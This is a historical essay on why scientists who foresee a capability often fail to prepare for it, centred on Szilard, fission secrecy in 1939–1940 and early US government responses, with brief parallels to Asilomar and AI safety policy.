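# Why scientists who foresee a capability on paper still fail to prepare for it

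## What counts as foreseeing a capability and being ready for it

In 1935 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in a few countries share their most dangerous results only with one another. Nobody had yet produced a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off the next, but Szilard thought one might someday lead to an industrial revolution or a bomb. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard expected many people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

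A capability is something that people or machines can reliably do, such as sustain a chain reaction or break a cipher. It is foreseen if someone's published or recorded reasoning described it as possible before anyone demonstrated it, and the time between the two is the lead time. In some cases from nuclear physics, biology and cryptography, the people who foresaw the capability were still unprepared when it arrived, and in others, preparation came in time. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same problem, because their safety policies have to cover abilities that their systems do not yet have. Szilard's complaint raises the questions of how anyone can tell when to act while the evidence is thin, and why people who accept a possibility on paper so often do nothing about it.

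A scientist's complaint that experts dismissed an idea does not by itself show that the idea was sound, because people with bad ideas can make the same complaint. Britain's leading physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

### Degrees of foresight

People use "foresaw" for anything from a hunch to an engineering budget, so it helps to separate four degrees of foresight. The atomic bomb went through all four. The dates come mostly from Weart and from Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), a conversation with a historian of nuclear weapons.

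- A conjecture with a missing piece: someone can say what would make the capability possible, but not whether that thing exists. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on a chain reaction without knowing of any element that would carry one.
- A possibility in principle: the known facts allow the capability, but nobody has a practical way to get there. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris estimated that a splitting uranium nucleus releases three to four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction a real prospect.
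- A costed route: someone has put a method, a price and a date on it. In late 1942 the American science administrator Vannevar Bush expected to spend $400 million and to start producing bombs around the turn of 1945.
- A demonstration: the first public or verified proof that the capability works in practice. The first atomic bomb exploded in a test in July 1945.

The project spent $2 billion, so Bush's cost estimate was off by a factor of five, but his date was off by only about half a year. Wellerstein attributes the accurate date partly to coincidence, because the work did not go as Bush had planned. Even so, an estimate like Bush's gives a government something to vote money for, which a conjecture does not.

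How well scientists foresaw a capability depends on exactly which capability one has in mind. In the spring of 1939, Joliot's group thought that reactor power was fairly near and that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were picturing a bomb made from tons of natural uranium, and they were right about that bomb. The weapons of 1945 used a rare uranium isotope and a new element, plutonium, and nobody had yet thought seriously about obtaining either.

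### Readiness, and four ways to fall short of it

A community is ready for a capability when, before the capability arrives, it has a measure that works, someone with the authority to use it, a trigger, and enough time to put the measure in place. A trigger is a stated observation that obliges a named party to act.

Any of the four can be missing while the others seem to be in place. Biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms relied partly on a weakened gut bacterium that supposedly could not survive outside the laboratory. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that it was hardier than they believed. The biologists did have authority behind them, because the US National Institutes of Health made compliance a condition of its funding. Szilard's attempt in 1939 to keep fission research secret had a weak trigger.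 Joliot received a letter saying that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks, and the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea.

In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the geographer Jared Diamond (2003) described a sequence of ways societies fail: they may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. Scientists cannot perceive a capability that does not exist yet and can only accept or reject an argument about it, so for them the sequence becomes failing to foresee, failing to believe, failing to act, and acting without effect.

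Enrico Fermi's experiments of the mid-1930s are a case of failing to foresee. Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and split its nuclei without realising it, and almost nobody else realised it until the end of 1938. Wellerstein says physicists expected a nucleus to gain or lose a particle or two and didn't consider that it might break apart. Fermi's response to the idea of a chain reaction in early 1939 is a case of failing to believe. He and Szilard both wanted to be "conservative" about it, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

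Wellerstein's example of failing to act is the "push-button" war, fought with nuclear warheads on rockets, that many people predicted in 1945. They believed it would come but did little except invest in the technology. Szilard's patent is an example of action without effect. The British Admiralty agreed in 1936 to keep it secret, but the *New report* on Szilard from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

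Disbelief can be reasonable. On the blog *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein argues that a reader of Szilard's patent in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed it, because it lacked an essential component and had wrong assumptions in its place. Fermi's doubt in 1939 was also reasonable, and an experiment could settle it. He helped run that experiment, and by mid-March the group had found the neutrons. Doubt of this kind causes a delay of a few weeks, but the delay is much longer when doubters don't say what result would change their minds.

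Precautions that had no effect can be hard to tell from precautions that worked. The hazards that worried the biologists at Asilomar turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows how well the precautions would have worked against real ones. A forecast can also suggest the wrong response even when it gets the mechanism right. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who worked out more than a century ago how carbon dioxide warms the Earth. He badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and expected the warming to benefit humanity. If governments had believed the forecast and burned more coal to help humanity, they would probably have done harm.

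### The time left

Preparation succeeds only if people can agree on a measure and deploy it before the capability arrives. Cryptographers use a related rule, Mosca's inequality, to judge when to start replacing a cipher.

The history of the atomic bomb shows how early preparation has to start. Szilard made his conjecture eleven years before the first test. The French neutron count, which showed that a chain reaction was possible in principle, came a little over six years before the test, and Bush's costed route came about two and a half years before it. A measure that takes five years to agree and deploy would therefore have had to start well before anyone could put a price or a date on the bomb. Szilard's complaint is partly sound, because evidence good enough to persuade a finance ministry arrives when most of the lead time has gone.

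Reaching agreement can use up the time available to act, even when the remedy is simple. Diamond describes how the Tasmanian government debated what to do about foxes on the island until about June 2002, when it committed a million dollars to eliminating them. By then there was a considerable risk that the money was too little and too late. Unlike the Tasmanians, who could see foxes, people preparing for a capability that nobody has demonstrated must also guess how much time is left, and at the lower degrees of foresight they have almost nothing to base a guess on.

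### A reference class with few members

Some people doubt that work on AI safety can succeed because so little like it has succeeded before. To test the thought one needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases from which to estimate the odds of a new one. Grace asked Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell which features made AI safety work look unpromising, and drew up six. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), from a project that researches the effects of AI, used the same six to search for precedents:

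- Novelty: the predicted event is unlike earlier problems.
- Low scientific concern: eminent and credible scientists are not very worried.
- Complex prediction: the reasoning is more complicated than, for instance, the basic physics of climate change.
- Specific solution: the response has little value if the danger never appears.
- Low feedback: the effort is a single attempt, without frequent signs of whether it is working.
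- Early action: work begins fifteen years or more before the predicted event.

Very few successful efforts have all of these. AI Impacts leaves open whether that is because few people try or because most who try fail, and only the second explanation would justify pessimism.

The four candidates on its page all concern nuclear weapons. It rates Szilard's secret patent a reasonably good example, though the date he expected is unknown and the bomb came eleven years later. The secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940 is a more specific remedy, since hiding results does little except slow other people down. The letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 came only six years before the bomb. The last candidate is *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs that burn indefinitely. It is hardly a specific remedy, since people write novels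 for many reasons.

Asilomar, often cited as proof that scientists can act in time, matches the list only in part. Grace finds that the risk was fairly novel and hard to reason about, that little feedback was available, and that most of the response was specific to that risk. But many of the most respected molecular biologists were worried, and the experiments that worried them were already feasible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. In 2015, Grace judged that concern about AI had weaker scientific backing than the concern at Asilomar, because AI researchers seldom led the work on AI's risks. That judgement now needs to be reassessed.

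The features probably explain much of the shortage of cases. Scientists tend to start worrying when someone finds the missing piece, and by then fewer than fifteen years may remain, as in 1939. Anyone who starts earlier has to pay for a remedy that has no other use, against expert advice and with no sign of whether it is working. Few institutions will fund that for long. Looser criteria do not produce many more cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for private actors who restrained themselves with minimal government involvement, and found six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development.

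### Hindsight and selection

With so few cases, two problems of method matter a good deal. The first is that hindsight makes vague predictions look exact. Szilard's patent will impress a modern reader looking for the atomic bomb because it describes a chain reaction carried by uncharged particles, but Wellerstein read the rest of it and found large gaps. Szilard's main example alternates between carbon and beryllium and depends on a double neutron, a particle that nobody had observed. Each reaction leads to just one more, so the chain could not grow explosively. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might give off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but by Wellerstein's calculation that reaction consumes energy. An earlier draft came closer by naming uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but Szilard removed the passage.

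A commenter on the blog objected that Ernest Rutherford had proposed double neutrons back in 1920, so the idea did not mark someone as a crank. Wellerstein accepted that double neutrons were legitimate speculation, but thought it odd to seek a patent on processes that needed them. Both points can be right. The patent work gave Szilard a framework, and when news of fission came, he saw at once where it fitted.

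Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), by Luke Muehlhauser, examined old forecasts of ten years or more and found many too imprecise to score. For example, forecasters in 1964 expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that forecast decades earlier if "wide access" means thousands of people than if it means billions. Few of the forecasters put a number on their confidence either. Forecasts can also be remembered as worse than they were. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, has a reputation as a failed prophecy of doom, but when Jonah Sinick read it for MIRI, he found that its central claim was conditional: collapse by 2100 was likely if exponential growth in resource use continued.

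The other hazard is that people choose which cases to remember by how they turned out. Muehlhauser notes that writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible list forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it is hopeless list the embarrassing ones. Grace similarly notes that the main actions at Asilomar achieved their immediate goals, which is perhaps to be expected since they were picked afterwards for their importance. Even careful researchers change their selection over time. In 2013 MIRI set Szilard's patent aside as a poor test of foresight, arguing that the destructive uses of concentrated energy were obvious, but it later published Grace's 72-page study of Szilard.

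When Sinick discussed the project online in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, a commenter objected that the ratio of successes to failures in such a set is almost meaningless. Sinick thought "meaningless" too strong, and said the aim was to find systematic differences between the successes and the failures, not to count them. That is the more defensible use of a handful of cases, but few histories record warnings about capabilities that never arrived, so the famous cases cannot show how often an early warning is right. Toby Ord (2022), writing about the atomic bomb, recommends treating its history as another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than a map, since the same development might not turn out the same way twice.

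The best protection against both hazards is to rely on what people wrote at the time, mistakes included, and to put the same questions to every case:

1. What did someone describe as possible, when, and with what degree of foresight?
2. What piece was missing, and when did it turn up?
3. Who disbelieved the forecast, and was that reasonable on the evidence of the day?
4. Did a measure exist, and had anyone shown that it worked?
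5. Who had the authority to use it?
6. Had anyone agreed beforehand on a trigger?
7. How long did agreement and deployment take, and how much time was left?
8. Did the measure change what happened?

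## Nuclear fission: physicists and the attempt to withhold publication, 1903–1940

Scientists talked about atomic energy for almost forty years before anyone had a way to release it. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked on radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford, called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might be waiting only for a detonator. He had good evidence that the energy was there, because radium gives off light and radiation without burning anything, but no evidence that anything could set it off. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, collected what scientists and newspapers wrote on the subject up to the end of 1939. Most of the predictions they found resemble Soddy's in combining a fair estimate of how much energy atoms hold with a guess about whether anyone would ever release it.

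### Predictions and "moonshine"

In 1911 the chemist William Ramsay told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that radium would make "an undreamt-of explosive" if it released its energy as fast as gun-cotton. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914. In a lecture that April, Rutherford thought the idea unpromising because every attempt to change the rate of radioactive decay had failed. By 1922 Francis Aston had measured atomic weights well enough to show that hydrogen would lose mass if it turned into helium. He calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to harness atomic energy eventually, but only after they had travelled to the moon.

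A few people asked what scientists ought to do about it. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that they must hold themselves responsible for the consequences of their discoveries. In 1927 the bishop of Ripon suggested, not quite seriously, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, answered that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". Aston's measurements supported Millikan by showing that only the heavy elements, which make up less than one per cent of all matter, would release energy by breaking up. But one per cent of what miners can reach is still a great deal, as Badash and colleagues point out, and Millikan left out fusion.

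In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons, and newspapers promised an end to manual labour. Rutherford replied in September 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. The arithmetic supported him. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. With each proton carrying a million electron volts, the experimenter put in about six million times as much energy as came out.

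So Rutherford was right about particle beams, and he had limited his claim to the means then available. He was also less sure than the headlines suggested. Around 1930 he had told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. In January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to make them in quantity using little energy, as a chain reaction does. But Niels Bohr said in the same month that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of releasing nuclear energy seemed.

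### Why fission came as a shock

Physicists expected nuclei to lose only small pieces because, in four decades of experiments, they had seen them emit only electrons, protons, or at most alpha particles (helium nuclei). Optimists hoped to make these known reactions more efficient, and pessimists doubted that anyone could. Hardly anyone considered a new kind of reaction. Badash and colleagues argue that useful energy required large chunks to come off a heavy atom, and that no scientist was prepared to believe this could happen.

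At least one scientist, the chemist Ida Noddack, proposed in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into large fragments. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Noddack gave no proof and her paper had little influence. Physicists could already have calculated from existing measurements that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. They did not do the calculation because they had no reason to think that a nucleus would split.

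The evidence came from chemistry. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were looking for radium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The standard method was to carry the radium out of solution with barium, which behaves similarly, and then separate the two, but the radioactivity stayed with the barium. They reluctantly concluded that the radioactive substance was itself barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium, though they allowed that "a series of unusual coincidences" might have misled them.

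Lise Meitner, Hahn's former colleague, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the physics at Christmas. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that an extra neutron could stretch until the electrical repulsion between its two ends tore it apart. The fragments would carry about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for the most energetic chemical reactions. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer at first argued that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the pulses on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs.

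### Doublings and neutrons

A single fission releases a lot of energy for one atom, but far too little for a person to notice. For fission to be useful, each one must cause others. Suppose each causes two more, so that the number doubles at every step and reaches 2ⁿ after *n* doublings. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare isotope that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. Since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, about 80 doublings are enough to go from one nucleus to the whole kilogram. At 200 million electron volts each, those fissions release about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, 99.9 per cent of it in the last ten doublings.

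Neutrons carry the reaction from one nucleus to the next, because they have no electric charge and nuclei do not repel them. But some neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and others end up in nuclei that absorb them without splitting. If each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction *p* of them go on to cause another fission, then each fission causes

*k* = ν × *p*

new ones. Below *k* = 1 the reaction dies out, and above it the reaction grows. In the example *k* was 2. With *k* = 1.1 the kilogram would need about 590 steps instead of 80.

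Experimenters can raise *p*, the fraction of neutrons that cause another fission, by purifying the material, rearranging it or using more of it. They cannot change ν, the average number of neutrons each fission releases, for a given nucleus and neutron speed. If ν were 1 or less, no arrangement would sustain a chain reaction, since some neutrons always escape or are absorbed without causing fission. If it were 2, more than half of the neutrons would have to split another nucleus, and if it were 3.5, about 29 per cent would be enough. The true figure is about 2.5, which requires 40 per cent, but in January 1939 nobody had measured it. Frisch was reassured by the existence of uranium deposits, which he thought showed that fission released too few neutrons for a chain reaction.

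### Szilard's idea and his patent

Leo Szilard had looked for such a reaction more than five years earlier. He left Berlin a few days after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and was in London when Rutherford made the moonshine remark, which annoyed him. He went to Cambridge to propose a chain reaction in which alpha particles would knock out protons and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford was exasperated because he knew how seldom such particles hit anything. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told Edward Teller. The rebuff may have turned his mind from charged particles to neutrons. On a walk in London, he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could keep a reaction going.

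Szilard began applying for patents in the spring of 1934, then looked for a part of the British government that would keep the chain reaction secret. In September 1935 he explained his ideas to the army's Director of Radiological Research at Woolwich. On 8 October the Director of Artillery, Coombes (1935), wrote to Szilard's agents that there appeared "to be no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as the War Department was concerned. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, says the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936 and calls Szilard's effort the earliest case of nuclear arms control.

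Wellerstein thinks Szilard had another purpose. He told Grace that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. A secret military patent would oblige security officials and technical experts to read the idea closely, and Szilard hoped they would then pay for research, but they didn't.

The patent had other faults besides the hypothetical double neutrons and the chain that could not grow. Szilard pictured a version of artificial radioactivity in which a neutron makes an atom unstable and the atom then emits another neutron or two. He had no experiment showing that any element did this. According to Weart, he suspected beryllium and later indium, and worked through other elements without quite reaching uranium. In 1938, two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, ruled out indium. On 21 December, the same month as Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw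 the patent. On 26 January 1939 he cabled the Admiralty to disregard the letter.

Szilard had his idea on a London street in 1933, more than five years before Enrico Fermi dismissed it with the word "Nuts!", and fission was discovered in between. The usual story presents Szilard as a visionary whom more eminent people ignored, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a recent retelling from If Anyone Builds It, goes straight from the first event to the second. The British physicists of the mid-1930s were judging a mechanism that did not work, whereas Fermi was judging one that did, though he did not know it yet. Wellerstein described Szilard to Grace as "half-crank and half-visionary" and thought that the British had shown some patience in making the patent secret at all.

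Wellerstein's argument is the stronger one for the 1930s. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934, and said that with a neutron reaction that released further neutrons "one is all set", but he did little with it. Nobody could do much with the idea until someone found such a reaction. It may have been lucky that the British did not fund a search. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that Szilard was later glad he had not started one in Britain, since it might have led to a German bomb before an American or British one.

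### Fermi and Szilard disagree

Szilard heard about fission from the physicist Eugene Wigner in Princeton in January 1939. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, quotes a letter he wrote immediately afterwards, saying that the news "revives all the hopes and fears" he had had in 1934 and 1935. His years of thinking about chain reactions gave him a very short head start. He went out in the rain without overshoes, caught a cold and spent a week or more in bed. Meanwhile Fermi, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Oppenheimer all thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week of one another. By Ord's account, only Szilard and Landau had considered a neutron chain in the previous six years. John Dunning of Columbia University may have been a third, since he wrote in his notebook that January that he had been considering one since 1932–35, but the idea was still rare until the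 discovery of fission made it obvious.

When Szilard recovered, he asked I. I. Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret. Szilard's memoir in *The Intellectual Migration* recounts the conversation that followed. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to his office to ask what he meant, and Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

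Fermi and Szilard disagreed about how to act on the probability, not about the probability itself, so each could think himself the conservative one. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard's recollection that the two rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war".

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium to look for the neutrons. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected them in a single afternoon. Fermi's group found them too, but Fermi still wanted to publish.

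### The pact of March and April 1939

The two Columbia groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Teller met Fermi in Washington and argued for withholding the papers. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay publishing the papers.

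Before they left Washington, they learned that Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had already reported in the 18 March issue of *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Columbia group withheld its results, Joliot would have to agree to do the same, because the group would know his results without him knowing theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department, who took some weeks to make it.

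Szilard's friends didn't wait, and on 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist close to Halban, cabled Halban a plan. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, which would record the date to protect each author's claim to priority but delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results in manuscript.

The scheme to withhold publication was workable, and only the French had not agreed to it. Patrick Blackett and Cockcroft promised British support. Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future results, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined in. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing without consulting him.

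Joliot's group had several reasons to refuse, which Weart reconstructs from their papers and later testimony:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The group expected to lose credit to anyone who broke the agreement, and with it the money to develop nuclear power.
- As far as they could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Joliot on 4 February, two days after Szilard's first letter, without a word about secrecy.
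- They doubted that manuscripts in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions already.

They also mistakenly thought the secret was out. Around 5 April they cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had described similar work by Tuve's group on 24 February. That work concerned delayed neutrons, which the fragments give off some seconds after fission and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction by themselves. Szilard explained the difference and asked again. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and that his opinion was "to publish now".

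Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too, partly because Rabi mistakenly concluded that the Columbia results had leaked. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, in Illinois, knew of them, but Szilard had told Goldhaber after Goldhaber promised to keep them secret.

Fermi valued openness as much as Joliot did, yet he had agreed to wait, so scientists' love of openness alone does not explain why the plan failed. Weart judges that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded the French that the plan was serious, but nobody of that standing wrote one. Even with such a letter, the other arguments against the plan would have remained, and any one laboratory could still have wrecked it by publishing.

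### What the French number set off

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was a full neutron too high. Columbia's estimate of about two was somewhat too low. A reader of the Columbia papers could think a chain reaction barely possible, because more than half the neutrons would have to cause another fission. Under the French estimate, a chain reaction could continue even if a much larger share of the neutrons were lost.

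German physicists reacted to the French paper within days. Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education about a talk on a "uranium burner" by his colleague Wilhelm Hanle, and the ministry called a conference for 29 April, where participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. Separately, on 24 April, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about an explosive. When war broke out, Germany was the only great power with a military office devoted solely to fission. Scientists in Britain also went to their government because of the French paper.

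Weart writes that Szilard and his friends came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously. Badash and colleagues think nobody could have suppressed the news in January, because scientists commonly make the same discovery independently once a field is ready for it. Their judgement concerns the discovery of fission, while Weart's concerns the number of neutrons it releases. By late March the whole world knew about fission and that it released neutrons, but only the teams in Paris and at Columbia were trying to count them. Silence from both teams would have withheld the number that led German physicists to approach their ministries. The Germans could eventually have measured it themselves, so silence would probably have delayed them by months.

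In her study for MIRI, Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts to withhold publication probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that the effect may have been small because the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

### Secrecy that held

Arguments for secrecy had failed, but the war led scientists in Britain, France and Germany to stop publishing on fission after September 1939. Physicists in the neutral United States kept publishing, and a new government committee on uranium left the decision to them. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they censor themselves.

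Szilard had started with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* in February 1940 to hold back a long paper in which he concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson were meanwhile measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more easily, and carbon would work only if it absorbed very few of them. Their measurements showed that it did. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept it secret.

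German scientists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is his best example of secrecy that worked, but Ord reports that Soviet scientists did publish on graphite, a form of carbon, as a moderator, and that the countries that could have used the information seem not to have noticed. German physicists might have overlooked an American paper too, although Fermi's name would have made that less likely.

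The same doubt applies to plutonium. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common isotope, would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. Turner had found the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published the first step of that route, the creation of neptunium, because they hadn't connected it with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Soviet scientists could have learned from the article, but according to Ord they found it only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium.

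Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found the arrangement that worked. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, and in June 1940 he got himself made chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications. He then wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him any paper on fission. His committee would pass the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. Authors would eventually see their work in print with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that when Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that winter, they submitted letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

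Breit's scheme was much like Szilard's of the year before, including its protection of priority. But it needed the cooperation of only one country, and it came from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences instead of a group of friends. It also came as France was falling. The physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who inferred that the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals. The secrecy lasted longer than anyone had intended. Wellerstein told Grace that the physicists' own censorship gradually became government and then military secrecy between 1939 and 1943, and that even the military planners had expected most of it to end soon after the war.

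### Why so few physicists considered the consequences

The debate over secrecy was about who should know of the research, and hardly anyone in 1939 asked whether physicists should be working towards such a weapon at all. Badash and colleagues searched the record of that year and found no body of moral or ethical opposition, public or private. When the American Physical Society met in April, its members argued about whether an experiment might blow up miles of countryside, but there is no record of anyone raising a moral objection. The historians give several reasons for this, some more convincing than others.

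One explanation is that a bomb looked like a task for the next generation. Much of what physicists did in 1939 is consistent with this. Bohr said in April that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". Fermi spent the summer on cosmic rays. In Birmingham, Rudolf Peierls hesitated to publish a paper on the critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs, but went ahead because he was convinced that ordinary uranium would not sustain one. The timing of later refusals also supports this explanation. The historians name several scientists who declined to work on the bomb, but none did so in 1939. Most refused in 1942 or later, when the weapon was closer.

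Some physicists thought in 1939 that a bomb might be near. Oppenheimer wrote in February that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might "blow itself to hell". Szilard told Weisskopf in March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane but could go by boat. Neither proposed stopping the research. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first, which explains their conduct better than a belief that the bomb was far off. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrote in 1939 that there was "no ethical problem", because every large laboratory would get the same results and America had to get them before Germany.

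A second reason, the historians argue, is that the profession did not teach scientists to think about the effects of their work and rewarded them for staying close to the data. As a general description, this is hard to reconcile with the historians' own evidence, since Soddy, Vernadsky and others had publicly warned about atomic energy for decades. It does explain why the warnings led to so little. They were about mankind and war, and nobody drew from them a rule that a physicist could apply to a paper or an experiment. Personal history seems to have mattered more than training among those who did act. Szilard, Teller, Wigner and Weisskopf were all Central European émigrés who feared the Nazis. But such a history was not enough by itself, since Fermi had fled Fascist Italy and still resisted their attempt to withhold publication.

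Third, no scientific body considered the matter its job. Scientific societies existed for scholarship and thought it improper to take positions on public issues. The American Association of Scientific Workers had a social programme but said nothing about fission. In 1936 Rutherford had doubted that even imaginative scientists could often foresee where a discovery would lead, and had proposed that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to watch for harmful applications.

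Of the three explanations, this one has the best evidence, at least for the failure over secrecy. In 1939 Szilard had to win over each laboratory separately, while in 1940 Breit needed a few weeks once he had a committee. The war had changed people's minds in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the committee's effect. Breit's committee also decided only which papers could appear and did not consider whether anyone should build a bomb.

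## Nuclear fission: how governments responded to the calculations, 1939–1946

American officials heard about fission within weeks of its discovery becoming public. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi to speak to its representatives. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which the government released six days after Hiroshima, reports that they expressed interest and asked Fermi to keep them informed. Nothing else came of the meeting.

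### The Einstein letter and the first $6,000

Szilard, Wigner and Teller approached Albert Einstein that summer with the narrower aim of keeping the Belgian Congo's uranium ore away from Germany. They went to him because he knew the Queen of Belgium (Library of Congress, *Einstein’s Fateful Letter*, 2020). The letter they drafted with him, dated 2 August, went to President Roosevelt instead.

Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future. He thought bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". A bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port but might be too heavy to carry by aeroplane. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep government departments informed, look after the supply of ore, and find money for the experiments, partly from private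 donors, but he did not ask the government to build a bomb.

War broke out before anyone delivered the letter. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, took it to him on 11 October, and Roosevelt told an aide, "This requires action," according to the FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011). Eight days later, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the Army and Navy each sent an officer.

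The Briggs committee met on 21 October 1939 and soon recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first money, $6,000, came in February 1940. In April the committee knew that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had turned to uranium research but made no definite recommendations, apparently because it was waiting for Columbia's measurements on carbon. By November 1940, fifteen months after Einstein signed the letter, the physicists had spent about $3,200 of the $6,000, and Columbia had just received the first contract, for $40,000.

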